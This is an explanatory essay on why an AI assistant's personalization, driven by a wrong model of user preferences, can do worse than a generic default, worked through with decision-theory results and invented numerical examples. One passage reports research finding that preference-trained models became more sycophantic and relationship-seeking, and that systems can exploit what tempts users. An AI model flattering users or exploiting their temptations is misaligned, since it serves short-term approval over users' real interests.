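# When a misspecified model of user preferences does worse than a generic default

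## What is being compared when an assistant personalizes?

An AI assistant personalizes when it lets a response depend on what it knows or infers about the individual user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of advice conversations, describes personalization as a shift from generic responses to responses tailored to one person. The alternative is a generic default, the response an assistant gives when it uses nothing about the individual. This is usually the response that suits users best on average. A generic default still depends on the request, so anyone who asks for one sentence gets one sentence.

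To personalize a response, an assistant needs a preference model, meaning its assumptions and estimates about what a user wants and how that shows in the user's words and choices. If the model is wrong, the user can be worse off than with the response everyone gets. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, includes examples of personalization helping and hurting. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory lists the usual sights. With memory, it plans the days around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning, all of which the user had mentioned before. In another example, the user is back home in California and wants takeout that is still open, but an assistant with an outdated memory suggests places in Singapore. An assistant with no memory would have no reason to suggest Singapore.

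Some products let users choose between personalized and unpersonalized responses. ChatGPT has an "Unpersonalized" setting for temporary chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and Google is rolling out a switch that turns personalization off for a single Gemini chat.

### How assistants store and use what they know

Most deployed systems personalize by putting text about the user into the system prompt, the background instructions that precede a conversation (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving memories, which are short notes such as the date of an upcoming trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process that also draws on past chats, and the 2026 version updates its stored information about the user over time. Claude saves individual topics, including communication preferences, which users can read and edit (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s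 chat search and memory to build on previous context*).

A written profile can also come from a questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues had a Google model turn each person's survey answers into a description of them, so that a score of 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task". The assistant received that description with every conversation.

Long histories do not fit in a prompt, so many systems search the history and insert only what looks relevant. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that Gemini selects pieces of a user's mail, photos and searches because the whole would overflow even a prompt of a million tokens (word fragments). The sample prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) insert the 20 stored memories most similar to the request. The result then depends heavily on the accompanying instruction. One version tells the assistant to use memories where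 relevant, while a more aggressive version tells it to match the user's usual level of detail even when no memory applies. Some requests are best answered without any history, and the method in *Less Is Personal* (2026) allows for this.

Personalization can also enter through a reward model, a program that scores candidate responses as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers use the scores to train an assistant or to pick among its drafts. An ordinary reward model gives everyone the same scores. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) use a design in which each response gets several shared scores, such as one for conciseness and one for formality, and each user has personal weights for adding them up. Kirk and colleagues tested a different method, which learns a set of numbers for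 each user and feeds it to the assistant along with the request.

### A running example: how much detail?

Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that when people ask for an explanation of a technical concept, some want a concise definition and others want a long explanation with examples. Suppose that level of detail runs from 0, a one-line answer, to 10, a full tutorial, and that each user has an ideal level. These ideals average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If they follow a bell curve, about two thirds of users lie between 3 and 7. The loss from a response is the squared distance between its level and the user's ideal, so a miss by 1 gives a loss of 1 and a miss by 3 gives a loss of 9.

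The default gives everyone an answer at level 5. A user whose ideal is 5 loses nothing, a user at 8 loses 9, and the average loss is 4, the square of the standard deviation. No other single level does better, because answering everyone at level *a* gives an average loss of 4 + (*a* − 5)². Moving everyone to 6, for example, raises the average loss to 5. Tailoring does better only if it brings the average loss below 4. If the assistant gives the user at 8 an answer at 7, the loss falls from 9 to 1. If it misjudges that user and answers at 3, the loss rises to 25.

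The numbers in the running example are invented, and it uses squared loss for convenience. In practice, a reader who misses a crucial step may lose more from a short answer than a bored reader loses from a long one. But there is evidence that tastes vary. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous responses. For a user with average tastes, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time, yet 9% of users prefer the shorter one. Length is not quite the same as detail, however. The estimates also do not track individuals over time, so their spread combines lasting differences between people with changes in one person's tastes from request to request. The running example assumes that each user's ideal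 stays fixed.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Before a new user types anything, the best available description of their ideal is the prior, the distribution of ideals across the population, which is a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The user then sends a request that suggests a taste for detail, and the assistant reads it as pointing to 9. The likelihood gives the probability of that evidence for each ideal the user might have. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probabilities after taking the evidence into account. If such readings scatter around the true ideal with a standard deviation of 2, the evidence is as precise as the prior, so the posterior centers halfway between them, at 7, and its variance is 2, down from the prior's 4.

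The expected loss of a response is its average loss, weighted by the posterior probabilities. Answering at 7 has an expected loss of 2, compared with 6 for answering at 5, so the assistant should move to 7 if the prior and the likelihood are right.

Fradkin and colleagues use the same method in simulations. Their prior is the estimated distribution of tastes among Arena users, and each choice between two responses contributes a likelihood. When a user has made no choices, the procedure gives whatever suits the average user, so the default is Bayesian personalization with no data. Text-based memory systems don't do this calculation. They might store a note that the user likes detailed answers, and the language model's training determines how much that note changes the response. These systems have no explicit prior, but an assistant that jumps from 5 to 9 after one remark behaves as if the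 prior had almost no weight.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly one set of probabilities describes data that another set produces. For true probabilities *P* and a model's probabilities *Q*, it is the sum over all possible observations *x* of *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If a user asks for a shorter answer in half of all conversations, a model that puts the chance at 40% has a divergence of 0.02 (with natural logarithms), and a model that puts it at 10% has a divergence of 0.51. Swapping truth and model changes the 0.51 to 0.37, so the order matters. As data accumulate, a model that cannot match the truth generally settles on whichever of its versions has the smallest divergence from the truth. This matters for personalization because the version that best describes a user's behavior may not give the best answers.

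### Three ways for a preference model to fail

Personalization can do worse than the default when the assistant has too little data. For a user whose ideal is 4, the default gives a loss of 1. One stray reading of 9 moves the posterior to 7 and raises the loss to 9. Further readings scatter around 4 and bring the estimate back toward it. The extra loss comes from estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

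Real histories are often too short for that to happen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed ratings by 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models. People differed stably in how much they rewarded length, but the median participant held only 6 conversations. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights on length and eleven other features from each half, the two sets of estimates barely correlated (0.02 on average). Predictions of which response a person would rate higher improved by 0.13 percentage points with the most useful personal information, and by 1.11 with a better model of the whole population that used no personal information.

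Fradkin and colleagues get a more favorable result. With 40 choices per user, personalization closes 58% of the gap in user satisfaction between serving the average taste and knowing the user's taste exactly. But their simulated users choose just as the preference model assumes, so a shortage of data is nearly the only thing that can go wrong.

**A wrong account of how behavior reveals preferences.** Suppose the user whose ideal is 4 writes most requests on behalf of a colleague who likes a 9. The readings scatter around 9, and each new one makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer. The loss approaches (9 − 4)² = 25. Such a model is misspecified because no values of its parameters describe the process that produced the data.

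Venkatachary's list of known problems with Gemini includes several such cases. Gemini may suggest more heavy-metal concerts because of a receipt for tickets that the user bought as a birthday present for their brother. It may also recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. The takeout suggestions in Singapore have a similar cause, since the memory treated a remark about one evening as a standing fact. Direct statements can mislead too. In PRISM, the relative importance that people gave to qualities such as factuality and creativity had no detectable relation to how much they rewarded length, so an assistant that took "factual and informative" as a request for long answers would be relying on an unsupported likelihood.

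Predicting a user's choices can be the wrong target. Suppose the user reliably picks the answer at 9 from any pair but learns more from the answer at 4. An assistant could predict every choice correctly and still have a loss of 25. Recommender systems have the same problem. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work by Anwar and Hardt that separates what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests and shows that a system can exploit the gap.

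Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preference ratings made models wordier, more sycophantic (likelier to flatter and agree) and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. Participants gave these traits higher ratings in the short term. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects, which their experiment did not measure. Wordiness is probably the most familiar of these traits. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) collects evidence that reward models and language-model judges favor longer text, although people often prefer short answers when the question is simple.

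The line between a wrong account of behavior and a wrong target is partly a matter of convention. A model that allowed for temptation could treat the choice of a 9 as biased evidence for an ideal of 4. The distinction still matters because an assistant can often learn from a user's later choices that it misread a purchase, but it can't learn from any number of choices that they are a poor guide to the user's ideal.

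### Which outcome counts

The criterion from here on is the outcome under the user's real preferences, not the outcome the assistant expects. In the example above, answering at 7 had an expected loss of 2 under the posterior, but the real loss is 9 for the user whose ideal is 4. The assistant's own forecast is also useless for deciding whether to personalize at all. A system that picks the response with the best expected outcome can always pick the default, so by its own forecast it never does worse than the default.

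Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, apply much the same criterion to remembered preferences. They judge a response by whether it fits what the user meant by the request, regardless of what the memory contains. Using a preference where it does not belong (over-personalization) therefore counts as an error, and this error was common in their tests.

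Many measurements fall short of this standard. Fradkin and colleagues report that a system given both the request and the user's tastes wins 65% of comparisons against the best single model, while a system given only the request wins 54%. They acknowledge as a limitation that the same estimated preferences both select and score the responses, with no new human votes. The scoring affects the result in another of their tests, where an assistant given written instructions about the user's tastes wins 68% of the time. A good part of that gain comes from added links, which are scored as valuable whether or not they work. If links were worth nothing, the figure would be 61%. Kirk and colleagues come closer to the standard, since 530 people judged the responses without knowing which system had produced them. However, ratings given right after a conversation show what pleased users, which may differ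 from what helped them.

### The default is a model of users too

The default amounts to a simple preference model in which everyone's ideal is 5, which is false for most people. Gârbacea argues that training on pooled preferences optimizes for an "average user" who may not exist. Lee and colleagues give the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two responses about the same and satisfies neither user. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the language model that is best for the average user is not the best one for 53% of users. The loss falls mostly on people far from the average. The default can also miss the true average. If the people whose ratings shaped the default liked longer answers than its users do, and the users' true mean were 4, answering at 5 would lose 5 on average instead of 4.

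So the comparison is between two imperfect models with different ranges of error. On this scale, the default's error is at most 25, because it always answers at 5. A tailored answer's error can reach 100, when someone who wanted one line gets a full tutorial. It can also be zero, which is true of the default only for users whose ideal is exactly 5.

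## Can knowing more about a user make an assistant choose worse?

An assistant that knows something about a user can still ignore it and give the default, so it seems that free evidence can never make its choices worse. Under certain conditions, this is a theorem. David Blackwell proved a general version in papers from 1951 and 1953, and I. J. Good gave a concise one in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler also finds the argument in the work of the statistician Leonard Savage, who reasoned that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

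### The theorem on free information

The value of information is the expected payoff of acting with a piece of evidence minus the expected payoff of acting without it. To show that it can't be negative, let *d* be the response with the highest expected payoff before the assistant sees any evidence. The assistant then sees a signal, such as a remark in the chat, and picks the response with the highest expected payoff given that signal. Because *d* is still available, the new pick is at least as good as *d* whichever signal appears. The same therefore holds on average, with each signal weighted by its probability, so the assistant expects to do at least as well as it would by choosing *d* without the evidence. The value is positive unless *d* remains a best response after every possible signal.

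In the running example, one reading as precise as the prior cuts the expected loss from 4 to 2, so its value is 2.

Blackwell's version also compares a more informative signal with a less informative one. If adding noise to signal A would produce signal B, then A is more informative, and a decision maker who sees A does at least as well as one who sees B in every decision problem.

These results assume that collecting and using the evidence doesn't itself lower the payoff. According to Wheeler, they also assume that the decision maker is certain to choose whatever has the highest expected payoff, keeps the same preferences over outcomes, and updates by Bayes' rule. The probability of each state of the world must be a single number that doesn't depend on the decision maker's choice. The averages in the proof use the decision maker's own probabilities. They match real outcomes only if the prior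 and the likelihood are right, and a misspecified preference model gets the likelihood wrong.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, prove a version of the theorem for personalization as part of a method for training AI agents. One of their examples is a request to plan a day in Tokyo, where some users would like a route built around museums and others a route built around anime. Let *z* be the probability that a given user prefers the museum route. If everyone must get the same plan, the best achievable success rate is the average *z* or 1 minus the average *z*, whichever is larger. An assistant that chooses separately for each user gets the larger of *z* and 1 − *z* every time. The average of these larger numbers is never below the success rate of a single plan, and the gain is

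average of |*z* − ½| − |average *z* − ½|.

Suppose *z* is 0.9 for half of users and 0.2 for the other half. Giving everyone the museum route succeeds 55% of the time, and choosing per user succeeds 85% of the time. If the two values were 0.9 and 0.6, both policies would succeed 75% of the time, because the museum route would be the better choice for every user. Choosing per user therefore improves on a single plan only if differences in taste change which plan is best for someone.

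The theorem assumes the assistant knows each user's *z*. An assistant that swapped the 0.9 and 0.2 groups would choose the preferred plan only 15% of the time.

### Exceptions that do not need a wrong model

More evidence can leave someone worse off even when all her probabilities are right. This can happen in games, for example, because other players respond to what she knows. Wheeler works through an example by Martin Osborne in which a player earns 2 if neither side knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 if she alone knows it. If she knew the state, she would be tempted away from the move that suits both players, so her opponent anticipates this and plays safe. An assistant that negotiates for its user could have this problem if the other side knew how much it had learned. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) discusses when people should pay to avoid information.

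Another exception concerns decision makers who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. New evidence can widen the set, and *When Ignorance Is Bliss* gives cases where it is better to ignore information relevant to the prediction.

Good's argument assumes that people are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that people who lack this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence. A developer deciding whether to give an assistant access to a user's history is in a similar position, because the developer can't be sure how the assistant will interpret that history.

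### When the assistant misreads the evidence

Morris and Shin (1997), in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, studied a decision maker who knows how common each state of the world is but is wrong about how often each message appears in each state. They found that receiving the messages can lower the decision maker's real expected payoff.

A numerical example from Whitmeyer (2026), *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, can easily be adapted to an assistant. Suppose half of the users who ask about some topic are experts and half are novices. The standard response has a value of 0 for everyone. A tailored response that skips the basics has a value of 20 for an expert, who saves time, and −30 for a novice, who gets lost. At the prior of 1/2, the tailored response has an expected value of −5, so the standard response is the right default. Tailoring becomes the better choice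 once the probability that the user is an expert exceeds 3/5.

Now suppose that every expert uses a certain technical term, but so do 7/9 of novices. By Bayes' rule, seeing the term should raise the probability that the user is an expert from 1/2 to 9/16. This is below the 3/5 threshold for tailoring, so an assistant that uses the correct rate for novices keeps giving the standard response. But an assistant that estimates that only 3/5 of novices use the term raises the probability to 5/8 and tailors its response.

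Out of 1,800 users, 900 experts and 700 novices use the term. Tailoring gains 18,000 from the experts and loses 21,000 from the novices. The net loss is 3,000, which averages 1.875 across the 1,600 users who use the term and about 1.67 across all 1,800. The assistant forecasts an average gain of 1 per user because it predicts that only 540 novices will use the term.

A small mistake can raise the probability from 9/16 to 5/8. If the assistant saw the term in the chat and again in a stored memory of the same chat, and treated these as independent evidence, it would arrive at a probability of 0.62, which is also enough to make it tailor its answer.

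### When misread evidence is still safe

Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, gives a test for cases with two states and two signals, here expert or novice and term or no term. Unless the assistant treats the signal as noise, misread evidence has non-negative value in every decision problem exactly when both of the assistant's posteriors lie between the two correct posteriors, in the same order. In the example, the correct posteriors are 0 without the term and 9/16 with it. The assistant would be safe in every decision problem if it raised the probability to 0.55 after seeing the term, but it isn't at 5/8, which is above 9/16.

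The outcome is worse if the assistant updates in the wrong direction. If its prior lies between the correct posteriors, the evidence then has zero or negative value in every decision problem. Clearer evidence makes matters worse. Suppose long, detailed questions mostly came from experts who wanted short answers, but an assistant took them as a sign that the user wanted a long one. The more reliably question length revealed expertise, the more often the assistant would choose wrongly.

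Morris and Shin's condition covers any finite number of states and signals. It assumes that the decision maker knows the prior, applies Bayes' rule to a possibly mistaken likelihood, and has finitely many options. For each signal *i*, let *q*(*i*) be the list of true probabilities that the signal appears together with each state, and let *b*(*i*) be the list of probabilities that the decision maker assigns to the states after seeing the signal. The evidence has non-negative value in every decision problem if and only if there are non-negative numbers ψ and φ such that, for every signal *i*,

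*q*(*i*) = ψ(*i*) *b*(*i*) + Σ [φ(*i*, *j*) *b*(*i*) − φ(*j*, *i*) *b*(*j*)],

where the sum runs over all other signals *j*. Moving the subtracted terms to the left gives a more intuitive version, close to one that Braghieri proves. Each mistaken belief must be a blend of the correct belief after that signal and the decision maker's own beliefs after other signals.

The condition is sufficient. Adding up the equation over all signals cancels the φ terms, so the prior is an average of the mistaken beliefs, weighted by ψ. The real payoff from following the evidence then has two parts. The ψ part is the payoff the decision maker would get if those beliefs were right, and by the theorem on free information it is at least the default's payoff. The φ part compares, at each belief, the response that looks best there with a response chosen after another signal, so it can't be negative. The total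 is therefore at least the default's payoff.

Braghieri also allows for a wrong prior and for updating that breaks Bayes' rule. The value of a signal is then the sum of three terms:

- its value to someone with correct beliefs
- plus the loss that the wrong prior would have caused without the signal
- minus the average loss from acting on wrong beliefs after seeing it.

His example is a British driver looking for the entrance to a German parking garage. The entrance is the right-hand gate in 80% of garages, but the driver thinks the figure is 20%. The payoff is 1 for finding the entrance and 0 for missing it. Without signs, the driver goes left and gets 0.2 on average. If the driver reads German, the signs raise the payoff to 1, so they are worth 0.8. A driver with the correct prior would gain only 0.2 from them. But if the British driver thinks "Ausfahrt" (exit) means entrance, the payoff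 falls to 0 and the signs are worth −0.2.

Evidence about individual users can be worth more when the default is badly chosen. Errors can also offset each other. In *The benefits of being misinformed*, Roel and Staab (2021) found that someone with a wrong prior who also misperceives information can do better than someone with only one of these problems. In their model, this happens only to people who are unaware of their mistakes.

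### Better beliefs can come with worse choices

Braghieri uses the same framework to measure how much information a person extracts from a signal, with a deduction for misreading it. One measure of this "meaningful information" extends mutual information, the standard measure in communication theory. In Whitmeyer's example, a correct reader extracts 0.12 bits from the technical term. The assistant's misreading reduces this by only 0.01 bits, to 0.11. By this measure, seeing the term makes the assistant's beliefs more accurate, yet its responses get worse.

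This is possible because each measure corresponds to one decision problem. The measure in bits corresponds to a problem in which the decision maker announces probabilities and small errors do little harm. In the choice between the standard and tailored responses, a small error does a lot of harm if it moves the estimated probability across the threshold of 3/5. So even if a test shows that an assistant's profiles of its users have become more accurate, its responses may not have improved.

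*Meaningful Information* (Braghieri, 2026) derives these measures from axioms and estimates them in three empirical applications, where they can differ sharply from the standard measures. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) develops a related measure for designing experiments when the model may be wrong.

### Overreaction is riskier than underreaction

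An assistant underreacts if its posterior lies between the prior and the correct posterior, and it overreacts if the correct posterior lies between the prior and the assistant's. In the running example, a reading of 9 should move the estimate from 5 to 7, so moving it to 6 is underreaction and moving it to 8 is overreaction.

Underreaction never does worse than ignoring the evidence. Suppose the assistant's belief after a signal is a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior, and that it prefers a tailored response to the default at this belief. Expected payoffs are averaged in the same way as beliefs, so the tailored response must be better than the default at the prior or at the correct posterior. The default is the best response at the prior, so the tailored response must be better at the correct posterior. An underreacting assistant therefore tailors only when the signal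 justifies it, though it may miss some chances to do so.

von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, prove the asymmetry in a setting with an adversary. The adversary knows how an agent misreads evidence but can't see which signal the agent received. It offers the agent a menu of options, and the agent can always decline and get 0. If the agent underreacts to every signal, no menu gives it a negative expected payoff.

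If the agent overreacts to even one signal, the adversary can make its expected loss arbitrarily large. The adversary offers an option that looks good under the agent's exaggerated belief but is bad under every correct posterior, then scales up the payoffs. In the example with the technical term, multiplying the payoffs by ten, from 20 and −30 to 200 and −300, would leave the assistant's choices unchanged but raise the loss from 1.67 to 16.7 per user.

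Von Beringe and Whitmeyer assume that the agent starts from the correct prior and that the correct posteriors are affinely independent. Under the second assumption, no correct posterior can be a weighted average of the others, and there can be no more signals than states. This matters for the result on overreaction because, when there are many grades of evidence, an exaggerated belief after a weak cue may be the same as the correct belief after a stronger one. The adversary's option would then be good for agents who had seen the stronger cue, so the argument for unlimited losses no longer applies automatically. With only two signals, the agent is safe from every menu if and only if it underreacts.

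Braghieri's version of the result on underreaction doesn't require a correct prior. However, it compares the assistant with how the same assistant would act without evidence, which may differ from the default users would otherwise get. Suppose a product's default is an answer at level 5, but its personalization system starts from a prior centered on 8. Without evidence, the system answers at 8 and has an average loss of 13, compared with 4 for the default. If it underreacts to what users tell it, it can reduce its loss below 13 and still do far worse than the default.

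Even a small change can be an overreaction. If a cue carries no information, the correct posterior equals the prior, so any change is too large. Given what Chen and colleagues found in PRISM, an assistant that makes its answers even slightly longer for people who value factuality is probably overreacting. For the same reason, a tempered posterior, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, leads to underreaction only when the data shift beliefs in the right direction.

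Von Beringe and Whitmeyer consider an agent that usually interprets signals correctly but sometimes mistakes one for another, as an assistant might if it occasionally took a sarcastic remark literally. However rare these mistakes are, the agent can be exploited, because some menu of options gives it a negative expected payoff.

These results describe the worst case, and most users do not have an adversary choosing their problems. Mild overreaction often does little harm. If the assistant in the running example reads a 9 and answers at 8 instead of 7, its expected loss is 3, half the default's 6 for that user. If it shifts answers by one level in response to a cue unrelated to users' ideals, the average loss rises by only 1. Overreaction is much more dangerous when a small change in belief triggers a response that could do serious harm, such as leaving out a safety warning because the user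 sounds like an expert.

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer cite a review by Daniel Benjamin, which concludes that people mostly underreact to evidence when an experimenter tells them the prior and how the signal works. They suggest that people may do this because underreacting is safer than overreacting. More recent experiments cited by Braghieri found that people underreact to strong signals but overreact to weak ones. Much of what assistants know about their users is weak evidence, so if language models had the same tendency, they would often overreact, which is the more dangerous error.

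### More evidence can still be worse than less

Underreacting to evidence is safe compared with ignoring it, but another example from Whitmeyer shows that an underreacting assistant can do worse with more informative evidence than with less. The payoffs and prior are the same as before, but the assistant's beliefs now move only half as far from the prior as they should.

Suppose first that the assistant can tell only whether a user has used a technical term. Two thirds of users have, and 3/4 of them are experts, while none of the other users are. After seeing the term, the assistant raises its probability that the user is an expert from 1/2 to 5/8, instead of to 3/4. This is still above the 3/5 threshold, so it correctly tailors its response. Its average payoff over all users is 5.

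Now suppose the assistant can also tell whether a user has used the term loosely or precisely. A third of all users use it loosely and a third use it precisely, and 5/8 of the loose users and 7/8 of the precise users are experts. Tailoring is right for both groups. But after a loose use, the assistant raises its probability that the user is an expert only to 9/16, so it gives the standard response. It tailors only for the precise users, and its average payoff falls to 4.58. An assistant that updated correctly would get 5 whether or not it could tell the two uses apart.

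Whitmeyer proves that this problem is very general. Among all updating rules whose result depends only on the correct posterior, Bayes' rule is the only one for which more informative evidence is never worse in any decision problem and is sometimes better. So if an assistant uses a rule of this kind that distorts the posterior, its developer has to check whether replacing coarse information about users with finer information improves its responses.

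### When the assistant understands the new evidence correctly

So far, the harm has come from misreading a signal or failing to fully use it. *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners* (Kornemann, 2026) shows that a learner who misreads some sources can end up with worse beliefs even after adding a source it understands perfectly.

In one of Kornemann's examples, an investor wants to know the returns of two assets. One source reports the first asset's return, and another reports the average of the two. The investor wrongly believes that both reports overstate the return available from the first asset, perhaps because of fees, and so underestimates the first asset's return but gets the second's right. A new source then reports the return of an equally weighted portfolio of both assets, and the investor interprets this report correctly. The investor's estimate of the combined return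 improves, but the estimates of both individual returns get worse.

The same thing can happen with two preferences. Suppose a user's ideal is 4 for detail and 4 for the number of worked examples, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistant has two sources of evidence:

- The user's requests indicate a level of 4 for detail. The assistant thinks that people ask for twice as much detail as they want, so it infers a 2.
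- The answers that the user saves have an average level of 4 across detail and examples. The assistant thinks that the detail in these answers is also twice what the user wants. With its estimate of 2 for detail, this gives the correct estimate of 4 for examples.

The assistant then asks how much material the user wants in total, and the user truthfully says 8, the sum of the two ideals. The assistant takes this at face value, but its current estimates add up to only 6. Under its assumptions, no pair of estimates fits all three pieces of evidence, so it chooses 1.90 for detail and 5.71 for examples, the pair with the smallest total squared error.

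| | Detail | Examples | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's ideal | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Estimate before the question | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Estimate after the question | 1.90 | 5.71 | 7.62 | 7.3 |
| Default | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The loss here is the sum of the squared errors on the two preferences. The question brought the estimated total closer to the truth but nearly doubled the loss. The assistant couldn't raise its estimate for detail without contradicting the user's requests as it understood them, so it attributed the missing material to examples. It then lowered its estimate for detail slightly to stay closer to the evidence from the saved answers. Kornemann calls this misinference substitution, where a correction along one dimension produces new errors along another.

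Giving the user's answer more weight would not help. If the assistant treated the total of 8 as certain, its estimates would be 1.88 and 6.12, and the loss would be about 9.

Asking about only one preference isn't reliable either. Suppose the assistant assumes that all of its evidence, about both examples and detail, is inflated by a factor of two. It then estimates both preferences at 2, for a loss of 8. If the user now states a preference of 4 for detail, and the assistant interprets this correctly, its estimate for detail improves to 2.4. But because its estimates must still fit the saved answers, the estimate for examples falls to 1.6 and the loss rises to 8.3.

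These calculations describe what happens once the evidence outweighs the prior. In Kornemann's general model, the learner receives noisy reports from each source indefinitely, so the harm doesn't come from a shortage of data. A correctly understood source is always harmless if there is only one quantity to learn, but with two or more, every source is harmful for some combination of other sources and misreadings of them, even if the misreadings are arbitrarily small. In the case of detail and examples, a slight misreading would cause only slight harm, but in other cases the harm has no upper limit.

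Kornemann also examines what someone must know to provide information that is sure not to hurt a learner. The provider has to know how the learner interprets its other sources, and knowing how those sources really work isn't enough. A provider who fully understands these interpretations can always design a source that does no harm and often helps. A developer can look up the interpretations if the assistant uses an explicit preference model. In a text-based memory system, they are implicit in the language model's training, so the developer would have to work them out by testing how the assistant responds to different combinations of memories.

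## How accurate must an individual estimate be to beat the average?

A developer can learn whether acting on an assistant's estimates of users beats the default by comparing those estimates with what users actually want, even if the developer can't work out how the assistant arrives at them. Under squared loss, the comparison reduces to a single number.

### The calibration slope

Let *D* be a user's true deviation from the default and *P* the deviation the assistant predicts. In the running example, a user whose ideal is 8 has a *D* of 3, and if the assistant estimates the ideal at 9, *P* is 4. The personalization strength *w* is the fraction of *P* that the assistant acts on, so it answers at level 5 + *wP*. A strength of 0 gives the default, and 1 gives full personalization.

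The loss for one user is (*D* − *wP*)². Writing E for the average over users, the average loss is

E[*D*²] − 2*w* E[*PD*] + *w*² E[*P*²].

The first term is the default's loss, so personalization beats the default only if the other two terms sum to less than zero. This requires *w* to lie between 0 and 2 E[*PD*]/E[*P*²].

The calibration slope, E[*PD*]/E[*P*²], is how much users' true deviation rises, on average, for each unit of predicted deviation. The best personalization strength equals this slope, and any strength above twice the slope does worse than the default. Full personalization has a strength of 1, so it beats the default only if the slope exceeds 1/2.

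An assistant can therefore exaggerate quite a lot and still do some good. If users differ from the default by 0.6 levels for every level the assistant predicts, acting on the full prediction is still an improvement. Moderate errors in the strength of personalization also lose little of the benefit, since half the best strength and one and a half times the best strength both achieve three quarters of the possible gain. Weakening personalization further only brings results closer to the default, while personalizing at three times the best strength does harm three times as large as the possible gain.

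Predictions can correlate highly with true preferences and still do worse than the average. Suppose an assistant ranks users perfectly by their taste for detail but triples every deviation from the average, so that it predicts 11 for a user at 7. The correlation is 1, but the slope is 1/3. Acting fully on these predictions would raise the average loss from 4 to 16 (ignoring the ends of the scale), while acting on a third of each predicted deviation would reduce it to 0.

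### How much data the running example needs

Suppose the assistant's readings of each user are noisier than before, with a standard deviation of 4 around the user's ideal. If the assistant averages *n* readings, the average has a noise variance of 16/*n*, which is also the loss from full personalization. The slope is the variance of the ideals divided by the variance of the predictions, or 4/(4 + 16/*n*).

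| Observations per user | Loss at full strength | Calibration slope | Loss at the best strength | Default's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 |

Full personalization has twice the default's loss with two observations, the same loss with four, and much less with sixteen. Even a single observation helps if the assistant gives it a weight of only one fifth and the default four fifths.

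If the assistant also has a constant bias, overestimating everyone's ideal by 2.5, the loss from full personalization becomes 6.25 + 16/*n*, which stays above 6.25 however much data it collects. Full personalization beats the default only if the squared bias and the noise variance add up to less than 4, the variance of the ideals. With a bias of 1, the noise variance must be below 3, which takes at least six observations.

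Even with the bias of 2.5, partial personalization can help. With unlimited data, the slope is 4/10.25, or 0.39, and moving that fraction of the way from the average to the individual estimate lowers the loss to 2.44. Subtracting the bias would work much better, but the developer would have to know about it.

If E[*PD*] is zero, as when a cue is unrelated to users' ideals, any positive strength does harm. If it is negative, as when an assistant misreads experts' long questions as requests for long answers, the harm is greater.

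### Two types of user

Many choices are between discrete options. Suppose there are two possible responses, each suited to one of two types of user, and 60% of users are the first type. A user prefers the response suited to their type with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Giving everyone the response suited to the majority satisfies 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of users. An assistant that guesses each user's type and is right with probability *q* satisfies 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which exceeds 58% only if *q* is above 0.6.

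The threshold is the majority's share. It doesn't depend on the 0.9 probability that each type prefers its own response, but that probability does affect how much guessing gains or loses. Guesses that are right 70% of the time satisfy 66% of users, a gain of 8 percentage points. If the probability were 0.6, the same guesses would gain only 2 points.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the base rate. If 80% of users belonged to the majority, an assistant that identified either type correctly 70% of the time would satisfy 66% of users, compared with 74% for the default. The assistant has no halfway response to give, so being cautious means requiring more evidence before departing from the default. Here, a cue pointing to the minority raises the probability of that type from 20% to only 37%, so the assistant should keep giving the majority's response.

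Zhang and colleagues propose a training method that reinforces an agent's behavior when its reward exceeds a baseline. Because rewards for different users can be on different scales, the method keeps a running average for each user, which helps set that user's baseline. In their analysis, this gives a more accurate training signal than a baseline pooled across users when the running average is closer to the center of that user's true preferences than the pooled baseline is.

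### Choosing the strength by shrinkage

In statistics, shrinkage means pulling individual estimates toward a common value. An assistant that acts on a third of each predicted deviation from the default shrinks its estimates two thirds of the way to it.

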